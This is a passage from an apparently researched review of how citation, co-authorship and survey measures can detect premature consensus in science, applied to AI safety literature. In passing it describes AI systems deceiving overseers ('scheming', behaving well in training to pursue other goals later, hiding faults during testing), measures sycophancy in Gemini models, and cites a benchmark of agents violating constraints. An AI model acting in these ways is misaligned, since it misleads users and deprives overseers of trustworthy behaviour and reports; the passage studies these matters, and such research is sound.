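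The study gives good evidence that a field can lack alternatives because nobody wants to propose them. Zollman's models leave out this route to early consensus, since the researchers in them all work on whatever they think is best. The study is less useful for identifying a premature consensus, because a famous scientist can deter outsiders while being right, and the newcomers' citations do not show that they overturned anything. If no outsiders arrive after such a scientist dies, the field may be well guarded, or it may have no better ideas to offer them. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying the results outside the life sciences, because fields such as particle physics and pure mathematics organise their work very differently.

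### Papers that stay at the top

Another possible sign is that a field keeps citing the same classics. For *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they again used the Gini index to measure how unequally citations were distributed among papers, and they also measured how much the order of the 50 most-cited papers changed.

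A rank correlation measures how much the order of a field's leading papers changes from one year to the next. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a list of five papers, swapping the top two gives 0.9. A field whose correlation stays near 1 has the same leading papers in nearly the same order year after year.

Chu and Evans found that when many papers appear in a subject each year, its leading papers tend to stay in place. New papers in large fields are less likely to disrupt existing work and seldom become highly cited, and those that do don't build up their citations gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that large fields may be trapped in their existing canon. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal essay, an immunologist with more than fifty years' experience says their paper matched his unease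 about how hard it has become to challenge accepted ideas.

The same pattern would appear if the canon deserved its place. Chu and Evans say in their supplement that a small new field might explore several approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because it is fruitful, and that their analyses cannot rule this out. A stable list of classics may also consist largely of papers on methods.

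As a sign of premature consensus, a fixed canon is therefore much like the first row of the table of invented figures, because it is probably common in large fields whether their leading ideas are right or wrong.

### Testing the signs on past cases

To find out how well a sign distinguishes premature consensus from sound consensus, researchers would have to measure it in past cases known to have been one or the other. Shwed and Bearman came close when they tested their citation measure on six questions whose answers are now considered facts, but they included no known premature consensus for comparison.

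Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) came closest to a large test in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*. They asked whether a field that attracts attention only from its neighbours is likely to lose that attention suddenly. They placed biomedical papers on two maps, one based on subject and the other on who had worked with whom. For each of 28,504 subfields, they calculated the average distance on each map between its papers and the papers that cited them. A short distance on the collaboration map means that the citations came mostly from people in the same circle of collaborators.

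A subfield counted as collapsed if its citations fell exceptionally sharply over two years, relative to its usual ups and downs, and stayed weak afterwards. By this definition, 4,480 subfields (15.7 per cent) collapsed. Subfields whose influence had stayed within a narrow social circle were more likely to collapse the following year. The odds of collapse were 74 per cent higher when a subfield's influence had spread one standard deviation less than the average social distance than when it had spread one standard deviation more, after adjusting for the subfield's size, age, growth and citations. Subfields in which star scientists had written a larger share of the papers were also more likely to collapse.

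This is a real forecast on a large sample, which none of the other studies offers. But it forecasts a loss of citations, which is different from being wrong. A field can lose citations because it has answered its question and everyone now takes the answer for granted, and a false belief can go on collecting citations for decades. Even if the same ratio applied to premature consensus, it would be a modest guide. If a widely spread subfield had a 10 per cent chance of being premature, a narrow one would have about a 16 per cent chance.

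The two papers that Kang and colleagues use to explain their method illustrate case-selection bias, which arises when researchers choose cases because of how they turned out. One is a 2002 paper on regenerating heart muscle, from a group whose work led to more than 30 retractions. The other is a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy, from a team whose research contributed to a Nobel Prize. The first gained citations quickly within a narrow circle, while the second spread slowly and widely. Researchers could make almost any measure look good by picking one notorious failure and one famous success. The 28,504 subfields are a much fairer sample, although Kang and colleagues took them from the work of star scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' dataset.

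Famous cases also mislead because historians tend to write about premature consensuses that proved false, which make better stories than those that happened to prove true. A collection of well-known examples will therefore contain mostly errors, and probably the most dramatic ones. The choice of sound cases matters just as much. If they are all as secure as the claim that HIV causes AIDS, a sign may easily distinguish them from the premature cases but fail on ordinary hypotheses, where people need it.

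Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. It may explain why people who knew that bacteria cause ulcers traced the field's mistake to Palmer's study. An expert who knows how a dispute ended may likewise think the losing side's early evidence was weaker than it looked at the time.

Data can also be affected by hindsight. Kang and colleagues rightly measured each subfield's spread the year before the possible collapse. However, they appear to have built their maps from papers published up to 2019, so a distance for 1995 could depend slightly on later research. Search terms cause the same problem, because researchers naturally search for the words that the winning side made standard.

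A better test would start with a list of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every cause of disease that the main medical textbooks of 1985 stated as settled. One team would calculate the signs using only papers available by then, with the thresholds fixed in advance. Another team would read the evidence of the time and judge whether it justified the agreement, without seeing the first team's results. The second team should also not know how each question turned out. This is hard to arrange for experts, but they could work from summaries that disguise the disease and the treatment. Alternatively, researchers could calculate the signs for today's consensuses, publish them and wait to see which consensuses hold up. This would avoid hindsight but might take decades.

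The two sets of results would supply the numbers missing from Bayes' rule. Suppose the list contained 200 claims, and the readers judged 20 premature and 180 sound. If a sign appeared in 12 of the first group and 27 of the second, its likelihood ratio would be 4, as in the invented example. With so few premature cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.4 to 6.6, so seeing the sign could raise the probability that a claim was premature from 10 per cent to anywhere between 21 and 42 per cent. Even this rough estimate would require reconstructing, for each of the 200 claims, what researchers could have known at the time. Šešelja and Straßer's work on ulcers does this for one claim.

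## What has been counted in AI safety so far?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some researchers make systems more reliable on unfamiliar data, some try to work out what happens inside them, and others work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended. Several teams have mapped this literature since 2022, but they have mostly counted topics and co-authors, which reveals little about what the field treats as settled.

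People also disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this conflicts with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. The definition would include a study of racial bias in hiring software, which most people would place in AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with fairness, accountability and the harm AI already does. At the other extreme, a critic in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a community that understands AI safety in terms of existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

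Anyone who wants to measure consensus in AI safety first has to decide whose work to include in the corpus. If it includes only people who worry about extinction, they will all agree on that concern because of how they were selected.

### Counting topics

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked how much safety research deals with problems other than existential risk. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and finished the search in November 2023. They then followed citations from 11 influential works to find more. This gave them 2,783 papers. They kept 383 and sorted them by the risks they addressed and the methods they used.

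The largest of their eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the question of whether an AI system would let people correct it. So a great deal of peer-reviewed safety work concerns everyday faults in current systems. But the search terms made this result likely, since anyone who improves an image classifier may well call it "robust". The count also doesn't measure what the researchers who wrote those papers think about existential risk.

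The review covered few preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and none of the online forums where many safety researchers publish. For an earlier study, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment writing from forums and blogs as well as papers, and used software to group it by topic. They found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields emerging in parallel.

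In 2026, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published a larger map, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They added 1,397 papers, mostly from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, which brought their safety corpus to 1,780. The most common subject changed from noise and outliers to system misspecification, which covers poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Part of this change may come from the coding, because the categories were slightly different and one person assigned them from titles and abstracts alone. But nearly four fifths of the papers were new, so the choice of corpus probably had a large effect on which subject was most common.

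The new map also compares the safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. A program turned each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The two literatures have grown more alike by this measure, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making prose more uniform. Even if the subjects really are converging, the two groups could still disagree about every problem they both discuss.

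*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracked topics in AI research from 2020 to 2025 and found that papers and citations grew fastest in safety and robustness. A field can grow like this because newcomers accept its main claims or because they want to dispute them.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied people instead of topics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove papers whose main subject was something else, leaving 6,442. They classified a paper as safety or ethics if all its keywords came from that list, and as mixed if they came from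 both.

They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. Homophily, the share of links that stay within a group, was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. For every 100 links between the groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The 100 cross-links count against each group separately, but only once in the total:

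- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

If authors had chosen their collaborators without regard to group, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent. Some of the gap comes from the method, because the same papers create both the links and the authors' labels. Suppose that a coin toss decided whether each paper counted as safety or ethics, and that each author took the label of most of their papers. Two authors with three papers each, including two they wrote together, would still get the same label 75 per cent of the time.

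Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the authors' labels. This doesn't correct the problem, because their method itself creates a link between co-authors' labels, and shuffling breaks that link. A fairer comparison would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again.

The three percentages also have no category for links to a mixed group, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the 83.1 per cent figure hides how many people had worked on both subjects.

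They also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. This is better evidence, because each paper's label comes from its own text. In this network, 71.2 per cent of links joined papers in the same group, compared with roughly half by chance. Safety and ethics researchers do seem to work apart, but less than the more quotable figure suggests.

The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and the figure was still 52.9 per cent with the labels shuffled. Most of the dependence on a few people would therefore arise in any network where some people have far more co-authors than others, whatever their field. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety–safety pairs and 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were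 slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

### Why separation is not consensus

Even a perfect measure of the gap between safety and ethics would not show whether safety researchers agree among themselves. "Power-seeking" is one of the safety keywords, so a paper arguing that advanced AI will try to gain power and a paper arguing that it won't both count as safety papers. If researchers on each side wrote only with safety researchers who agreed with them, homophily would be 100 per cent even though the field was evenly divided.

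Separation could still matter indirectly. Miller's condition of social diversity suggests that a group has less reason to trust its own agreement if it rarely works with people who start from different assumptions. But separation can also keep a neglected idea alive, as sparse communication sometimes did in Zollman's models. Finding out which is happening here would require looking at what each group believes and whether objections from one reach the other. Co-authorship is a poor guide to that because researchers can read and answer people they don't write with.

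### Is AI research as a whole growing more alike?

Safety researchers study systems that other AI researchers build, so they may inherit some of the wider field's assumptions. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that benchmarks, which are shared tests with numerical scores, led AI research to a single dominant approach. According to their history, the US government pushed the field towards such tests in the late 1980s, after earlier work had disappointed its funders. Scores made progress easy to see and helped newcomers contribute quickly, but they also discouraged researchers from exploring methods that would score badly at first. AI research eventually became devoted to ever-larger deep learning models, which are networks of many layers that learn from data.

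If this is right, papers should have become more similar. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured the similarity of papers in five disciplines, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They treated each paper as a list of its words and how often each appears, and calculated the average Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of papers. In its usual form, this is

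distance = √[ ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M) ]

Here P and Q are the two papers' word shares, M is the average of the two, and D measures how far one set of shares departs from another. The distance is 0 if the papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. If each paper consists of two words used equally often, and the papers share one of those words, the distance is 0.71.

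In physics and mathematics the average distance hardly changed. In computer science it fell almost steadily from 2015, and slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues examined the most common technical terms and concluded that the discipline was converging on deep learning and generative AI. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI writing tools can't have started it.

This measure can easily mislead. Standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions accounted for much of the similarity among the biomedical papers, which also seemed to be growing more alike, especially after 2022. When the team removed 105 such phrases, most of the apparent convergence in technical terms disappeared. Computer science papers have also become more standardised, with the share that follow one seven-part layout rising from 1 to 19 per cent. The team published filtered results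 only for the biomedical papers, so formatting could explain a little of the trend in computer science, though probably not most of it.

The finding fits Koch and Peterson's account but doesn't show that benchmarks were the cause, because a popular new subject would also make papers more alike. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that major topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Fewer than 340 papers a year had keywords about language models up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025.

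These counts are good evidence that attention in AI has become concentrated, but weak evidence that researchers agree on any particular claim. People can study language models because they think the technology will lead to human-level AI, because they think it won't, or because their employer sells it.

### How a community comes to share beliefs

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) tried to explain how people in AI safety come to think alike. They studied four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these form a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant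 future.

They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of very capable AI) and follows online debates about the future of humanity. This leads to a job building language models at a technology company, where the student keeps up with safety papers through the same forums. In this account, people learn which questions matter and which arguments count through the same activities that recruit them.

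If many researchers arrived this way, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they would have learned the same arguments from the same places. This is a plausible route to premature consensus. Ahmed and colleagues say people need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims, but they did not set out to judge whether its beliefs go beyond the evidence. They also chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Physicists and economists also have prizes, career advice and favourite books, so showing that AI safety is unusual would require a comparison.

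The study's finding that members of this community share ideas may also be circular, because an interest in these ideas brought them together. Most of the people who wrote the papers on noisy data in the 2025 review may have no connection with the community.

The early response on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, was not very informative. A post sharing the paper's abstract and introduction received three short comments. Two were about how hard the text was to read, and in the third, the poster explained that they hadn't written the paper. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* discusses a similar criticism at more length, with contributions from researchers in and near the field. It suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. One concern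 is that their work often bypasses peer review.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight principles for how researchers should document and check safety claims. Navaie argues that alignment claims are unusually hard to prove. Most AI researchers need to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers need to show that it will not do something, even in rare conditions or when someone is trying to make it fail. The system might also hide its faults during testing.

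Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. With ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A larger study with two coders is under way.

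Independent checks help to show whether the evidence justifies a consensus. But Navaie's measure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A new paper can cite an audit done before publication, but it can hardly cite a replication of its own result, because nobody has had a chance to attempt one. The measure might also come out at zero in fields where replication is common. Searching for later attempts to reproduce papers that are a few years old would be more informative.

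### What safety researchers say when asked

Surveys can reveal disagreement that doesn't appear in papers. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett reported a survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very uncertain about their own estimates. This is some evidence against a consensus at the time on how a catastrophe would happen. It doesn't rule out a consensus on broader claims, such as that the danger deserves serious study, which people would probably need to accept before taking a job in the field.

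The 2025 review gives a different impression of the field, since its largest group of papers was about noise and outliers. The two results don't conflict, because the survey went to researchers at organisations that work on AI risk, while the review collected papers from anyone whose work matched the search.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI, took a more open approach. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked people in the field how AI might lead to catastrophe, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer also asked them to answer from their own understanding and defer to others as little as possible. This instruction is useful because people who all defer to the same few experts can appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. The question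 about mistakes also invited criticism that might never appear in a paper. But asking which research would best reduce existential risk assumes there is a risk to reduce.

Neither project can show whether the literature makes the field look more united than it is, as may have happened in Alzheimer's research. To find out, researchers would need to choose a specific claim, count the papers that rely on it, and survey the people who wrote them. Opinions may also have shifted since 2021 and early 2024, because AI systems have changed so much.

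### Has anyone coded the papers for what they claim?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped subjects and methods, Roytburg and Miller mapped the collaboration network, and Navaie recorded research practices in a pilot. None of them sorted papers by whether they accept, assume or dispute a named hypothesis, the way Daly did for amyloid.

The closest study found is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which examines what influential alignment papers take for granted about human values. It uses hand-scoring of 94 papers for their philosophical positions. This is stance coding applied to assumptions, which matter more for premature consensus than explicit endorsements do.

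The sample limits what the scores can show about the field, though. The authors began with four highly cited papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. These papers helped establish the practice of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output, so the sample probably contains many researchers who use that approach and few who reject it. Daly's corpus, built around a single founding paper, had a similar limit.

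Philosophical positions are also harder to test than hypotheses about a disease. If nearly all 94 papers treated people's stated preferences as a good guide to their values, critics could reasonably call that view narrow. But to call it premature, they would have to say what evidence the authors should have waited for.

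## Why do these measures lose validity in a field as fast as AI safety?

The measures described so far work best when researchers have time to read, cite and answer a paper before their field changes. In AI safety, they often don't. Most of the resulting errors make dissent look rarer than it is, but some make it look more common. Only some of these errors have a good correction.

### Growth

Suppose that 5 per cent of a field's papers draw a published reply, and that each reply appears two years after its target. If the field published 1,000 papers in 2023 and another 1,000 in 2025, the 50 replies to the first group make up 5 per cent of the output for 2025. If the field doubled every year instead, it published 4,000 papers in 2025. The same 50 replies are then only 1.25 per cent of the output, although people were just as willing to dissent. In general,

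measured reply rate = true reply rate / g^L

where g is the factor by which the field grows each year and L is the number of years a reply takes.

Safety research may really be growing this fast. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, slightly more than doubling each year on average. Growth is slower under broader definitions. ETO, which tracks AI research, reports that safety articles with American authors increased by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent. For AI research in general, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a tenfold increase at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024.

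The same true reply rate of 5 per cent would look different in each of these literatures:

| Literature | Growth per year | Replies as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| A field that doesn't grow | 0% | 5.0% |
| Safety articles with American authors (ETO) | 11% | 4.1% |
| Five leading AI conferences | 26% | 3.2% |
| Safety articles with Chinese authors (ETO) | 36% | 2.7% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | 107% | 1.2% |

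Dividing the number of replies by the number of papers published in the year their targets appeared corrects for the field's growth. In the example, 50 replies divided by the 1,000 papers of 2023 gives 5 per cent, however fast the field grew.

This correction assumes that the number of replies depends on how many papers there are to criticise, but it could depend on how many critics there are. If one paper in twenty is a reply every year, the 4,000 papers of 2025 include 200 replies to the 1,000 papers of 2023. The uncorrected rate of 5 per cent is then right, and the corrected rate of 20 per cent would wrongly suggest that researchers had become more critical. Reporting both rates is safest.

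The number of expert critics in AI safety has probably grown more slowly than the number of papers. A forum post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field had 400 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of about 40 per cent a year.

The error reverses when growth slows. If the doubling field stopped growing after 2025, replies would rise from 1.25 per cent of output to 2.5 per cent in 2026 and 5 per cent in 2027, which would look like a revival of dissent.

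Growth does not dilute the dissent rate per citing sentence in the same way, because each new paper adds citing sentences, but longer reference lists do. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average reference section in computer science grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. If authors criticise as many works as before but cite nearly twice as many, this rate falls by almost half. Counting critical citations per paper avoids this problem.

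### Short citation histories

Any count of how many AI safety papers have ever been criticised will come out too low, because many of the papers are too new. About 59 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's six-year corpus appeared in its final year, and few of those can have drawn much published criticism yet. In the language-processing papers that Liu and colleagues studied, the works that authors contrasted with their own were 2.25 years old on average. Slower signs, such as a fall in citations to criticised papers, can't be measured yet. In immunology that fall took eight years or more, and no paper in Silva's corpus is that old.

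To compare papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, for example, researchers can count only the criticism each paper receives in its first twelve months. This gives every paper the same amount of time to attract criticism, but it misses criticism that takes longer to produce, such as a failed replication.

In a young field, modularity can fall even if nobody has come to agree about anything. New papers have few links to each other, so their network divides easily into separate groups and its modularity is high. Ten unconnected pairs of papers, for example, have a modularity of 0.9. As later papers cite across the pairs, modularity falls, which Shwed and Bearman would read as a sign of consensus. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gives and receives, and see whether the shuffled networks show the same fall.

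### New names for old ideas

When researchers rename an idea, a count based on search terms can make it look like a new one. Safety researchers used to write about "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Many now call much the same thing "scheming".

Suppose 40 of every 100 papers rely on some idea, and researchers then adopt a new name for it in 25 of those 40. A search for the old name would show the idea's dominance share falling from 40 to 15 per cent, while a map of topics would show a new subject growing quickly. Dissent would also seem to disappear, because the old objections use the old name and a search for the new one would miss them.

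*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) shows this problem in one small area, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its search found 112 studies but missed seven influential works, which the reviewers then added. Several of the seven used older terms, and some were not in the databases. The search missed about 6 per cent of the 119 works, and may have missed more, because the reviewers could add only works they already knew about.

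To account for changes in terminology, researchers usually ask people who know the field's history to list the terms used in each period. They can also follow citations forward from early works, as Adams and Light did, because authors who rename an idea often still cite its source. Language models can classify papers by meaning, but someone has to check that they recognise an idea under both its old and new names.

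AI writing tools are also changing how often ordinary words are used. Of 14,484 common words that Bekkerman and colleagues examined, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022 and 199 less frequent, with the strongest changes in computer science. The results of a dissent search based on a dozen signal words could drift if models phrase disagreement differently. Measures that use a paper's whole vocabulary are less exposed, because the affected words are a tiny part of it. Most other trends in scientific writing that Bekkerman and colleagues measured continued much as before after 2022.

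### Work that the indexes miss

ETO notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. Much of the work appears on forums and company blogs, and in system cards, where companies describe how they tested a new model. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's corpus grew more than fourfold when they also searched organisations' websites.

Criticism is probably even harder to find than the work it criticises. *Position* (2025), which proposes a track for refutations at machine-learning conferences, points out that these conferences have no official process for correcting errors in accepted papers. It lists several leading papers that reputable researchers contested in public. Critics with nowhere to submit a reply may instead write blog posts or forum comments, which citation indexes do not record.

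Leaving out sources such as forums lowers measured dissent, but adding them would not necessarily lower the dominance share, because many people on a forum may share the leading view and repeat it in every post. Objecting on a forum also takes much less effort than objecting in a journal, so a forum's dissent rate isn't comparable with a rate from papers. It makes more sense to report each kind of source separately than to pool them.

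Comparing the results of two searches gives an estimate of how many relevant documents both missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 300 relevant documents, following citations finds 200, and 150 documents appear in both sets. The keyword search found 150 of the 200 documents that the other method found, or three quarters. If the two methods are independent, it also found about three quarters of all relevant documents, so there are about 400 in total. Together, the two searches found 350 different documents and missed about 50.

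Both methods find well-known papers most easily, so they aren't independent, and the true number missed is usually higher than the estimate. Neither method will find a forum comment that nobody cites.

### Results that companies do not publish

Companies produce a large share of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from a group of leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies published 255 papers on safety and reliability, about 37 per cent of the total, and the universities published 438.

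At least one of these companies has made publishing harder. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (Fortune, 2026). Researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). All three articles rely on the *Financial Times* report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

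If the report is right, most of the missing results are unflattering, and the published record makes current models look better than they are. Withholding even a few papers could greatly change a count of dissent. Suppose 14 of the 693 safety papers, or 2 per cent, disputed a popular claim about a method's safety. If companies had held back one paper for every ten they published, or 25 papers, and all of these also disputed the claim, the true dissent rate would be 39 in 718, or 5.4 per cent. These figures are invented. Companies may also hold back favourable results that would help a competitor.

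An embargo distorts the count even when every paper eventually appears. If a field's literature doubles each year, it grows by 41 per cent in six months, so a criticism delayed that long makes up a smaller share of the papers published around it.

A register of planned safety evaluations, like those for medical trials, would let outsiders see which results were never published. Without one, researchers can only calculate, as above, how many unpublished results would be needed to change their conclusion.

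### Critics who leave or publish elsewhere

The share of dissenting papers can also fall because critics leave the field. If ten of a hundred researchers reject the leading approach and everyone writes one paper a year, 10 per cent of papers will be dissenting. If five of the critics then quit, the share drops to 5 in 95, or 5.3 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

It isn't known how often agreement in AI safety grows because critics stop publishing. Records of job changes are a poor substitute for this information because they don't give people's reasons. Fortune reports figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some may have left because of publishing restrictions or a disagreement about safety, but others surely left for better offers,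 and most stayed in AI. It would be better to classify how critical authors' work was before they stopped publishing on a subject. If those who stopped had been more critical than those who continued, some of the later agreement would come from departures. Interviews could then establish why they left.

Other critics keep publishing, but under another field's label. The boundary between safety and ethics is disputed, and a corpus of safety papers leaves out people who think safety researchers worry about the wrong harms. Silva found that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at the mainstream conferences, while three small ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the papers focused on race. Only 3 of those 254 papers described racial harm in safety terms.

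Some of this separation comes from the definitions. Silva's classifier had to give each paper one main label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so it would seldom have labelled a paper about racial harm as safety. But a researcher who built a corpus from the safety label alone would still miss these authors and Silva's own critique of the field.

Counting every paper that cites the safety literature, whatever its label, would recover much of the missing dissent. Coders should then separate objections to a claim from objections to a field's priorities, because a critic who thinks that safety researchers neglect racism isn't necessarily disputing any of their results.

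### Claims that go out of date

AI safety researchers study systems that companies replace every few months, whereas ulcers and Alzheimer's disease are much the same as they were in 1950. A later result in AI safety can therefore contradict an earlier one without showing that the earlier one was wrong.

For example, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in several generations of Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71, where a higher score means more sycophancy. In generation 3.0, the Pro models averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Someone who reported in 2025 that the larger Gemini model was more sycophantic was right about the models they tested. That claim is now outdated, even though nobody has refuted it.

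Models don't change in a consistent direction from one version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four, with the largest increase, 22.8 percentage points, in xAI's Grok.

Coders who treat every contrary result as criticism will overstate dissent in a fast-moving field. A better rule is to ask whether the original result would hold if someone repeated the experiment on the original model. A result that would hold there but fails on newer models is outdated, while one that would fail on the original model too is refuted.

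Often nobody can run this test, because the company has withdrawn the model or the paper didn't identify it precisely. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that tested generative AI. Only seven gave a dated model version or something equally exact, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

In the same audit, the newest model in a study was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. But three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 had tested models that were between 455 and 722 days old. Iacono chose the 40 studies for their variety and coded them alone, so the figures are only a rough guide to the wider literature.

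*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, using 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in applied subjects such as medicine, law and education. It placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The papers' lag was growing by about four points a year.

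The true gap may be smaller. Most papers did not report when their models were tested, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. Among the 746 scored papers that reported a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates make the gap look larger than it is, or authors who report dates also tend to use stronger models.

Publication lag affects the dominance share most. A database searched in late 2026 will contain many papers that tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the share may still show support for a claim that most researchers have already dropped. Counting papers by the date of the experiment would help, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4 per cent of full texts give that date.

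Whether a finding is outdated or refuted also depends on how broadly it was stated. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. A better model can disprove the claim that language models cannot do a task, but not the claim that one model failed a test of it in 2024. Coders should therefore record the scope of each claim as well as its content. A consensus on a broad claim may be premature even when every experiment behind it was sound, because the evidence covers only a few models from one period.

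### Language models that write the citations

Measured dissent could fall even if researchers' opinions stay the same, because researchers now use language models to help write their papers. Liu and colleagues tested how models write citations, using 1,746 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2025. They removed each of the 63,944 sentences that contained a citation and had six models write a replacement. They gave the models the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the original and the replacement as supporting, contrasting or mentioning the cited work.

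Of the authors' citations, 19 per cent were contrasting, 21 per cent supporting and 60 per cent mentioning. The models' contrasting share ranged from 10.7 to 17.2 per cent, and five of the six models produced more supporting citations than the authors had. GPT-5.1's citations were 14 per cent contrasting and 41 per cent supporting.

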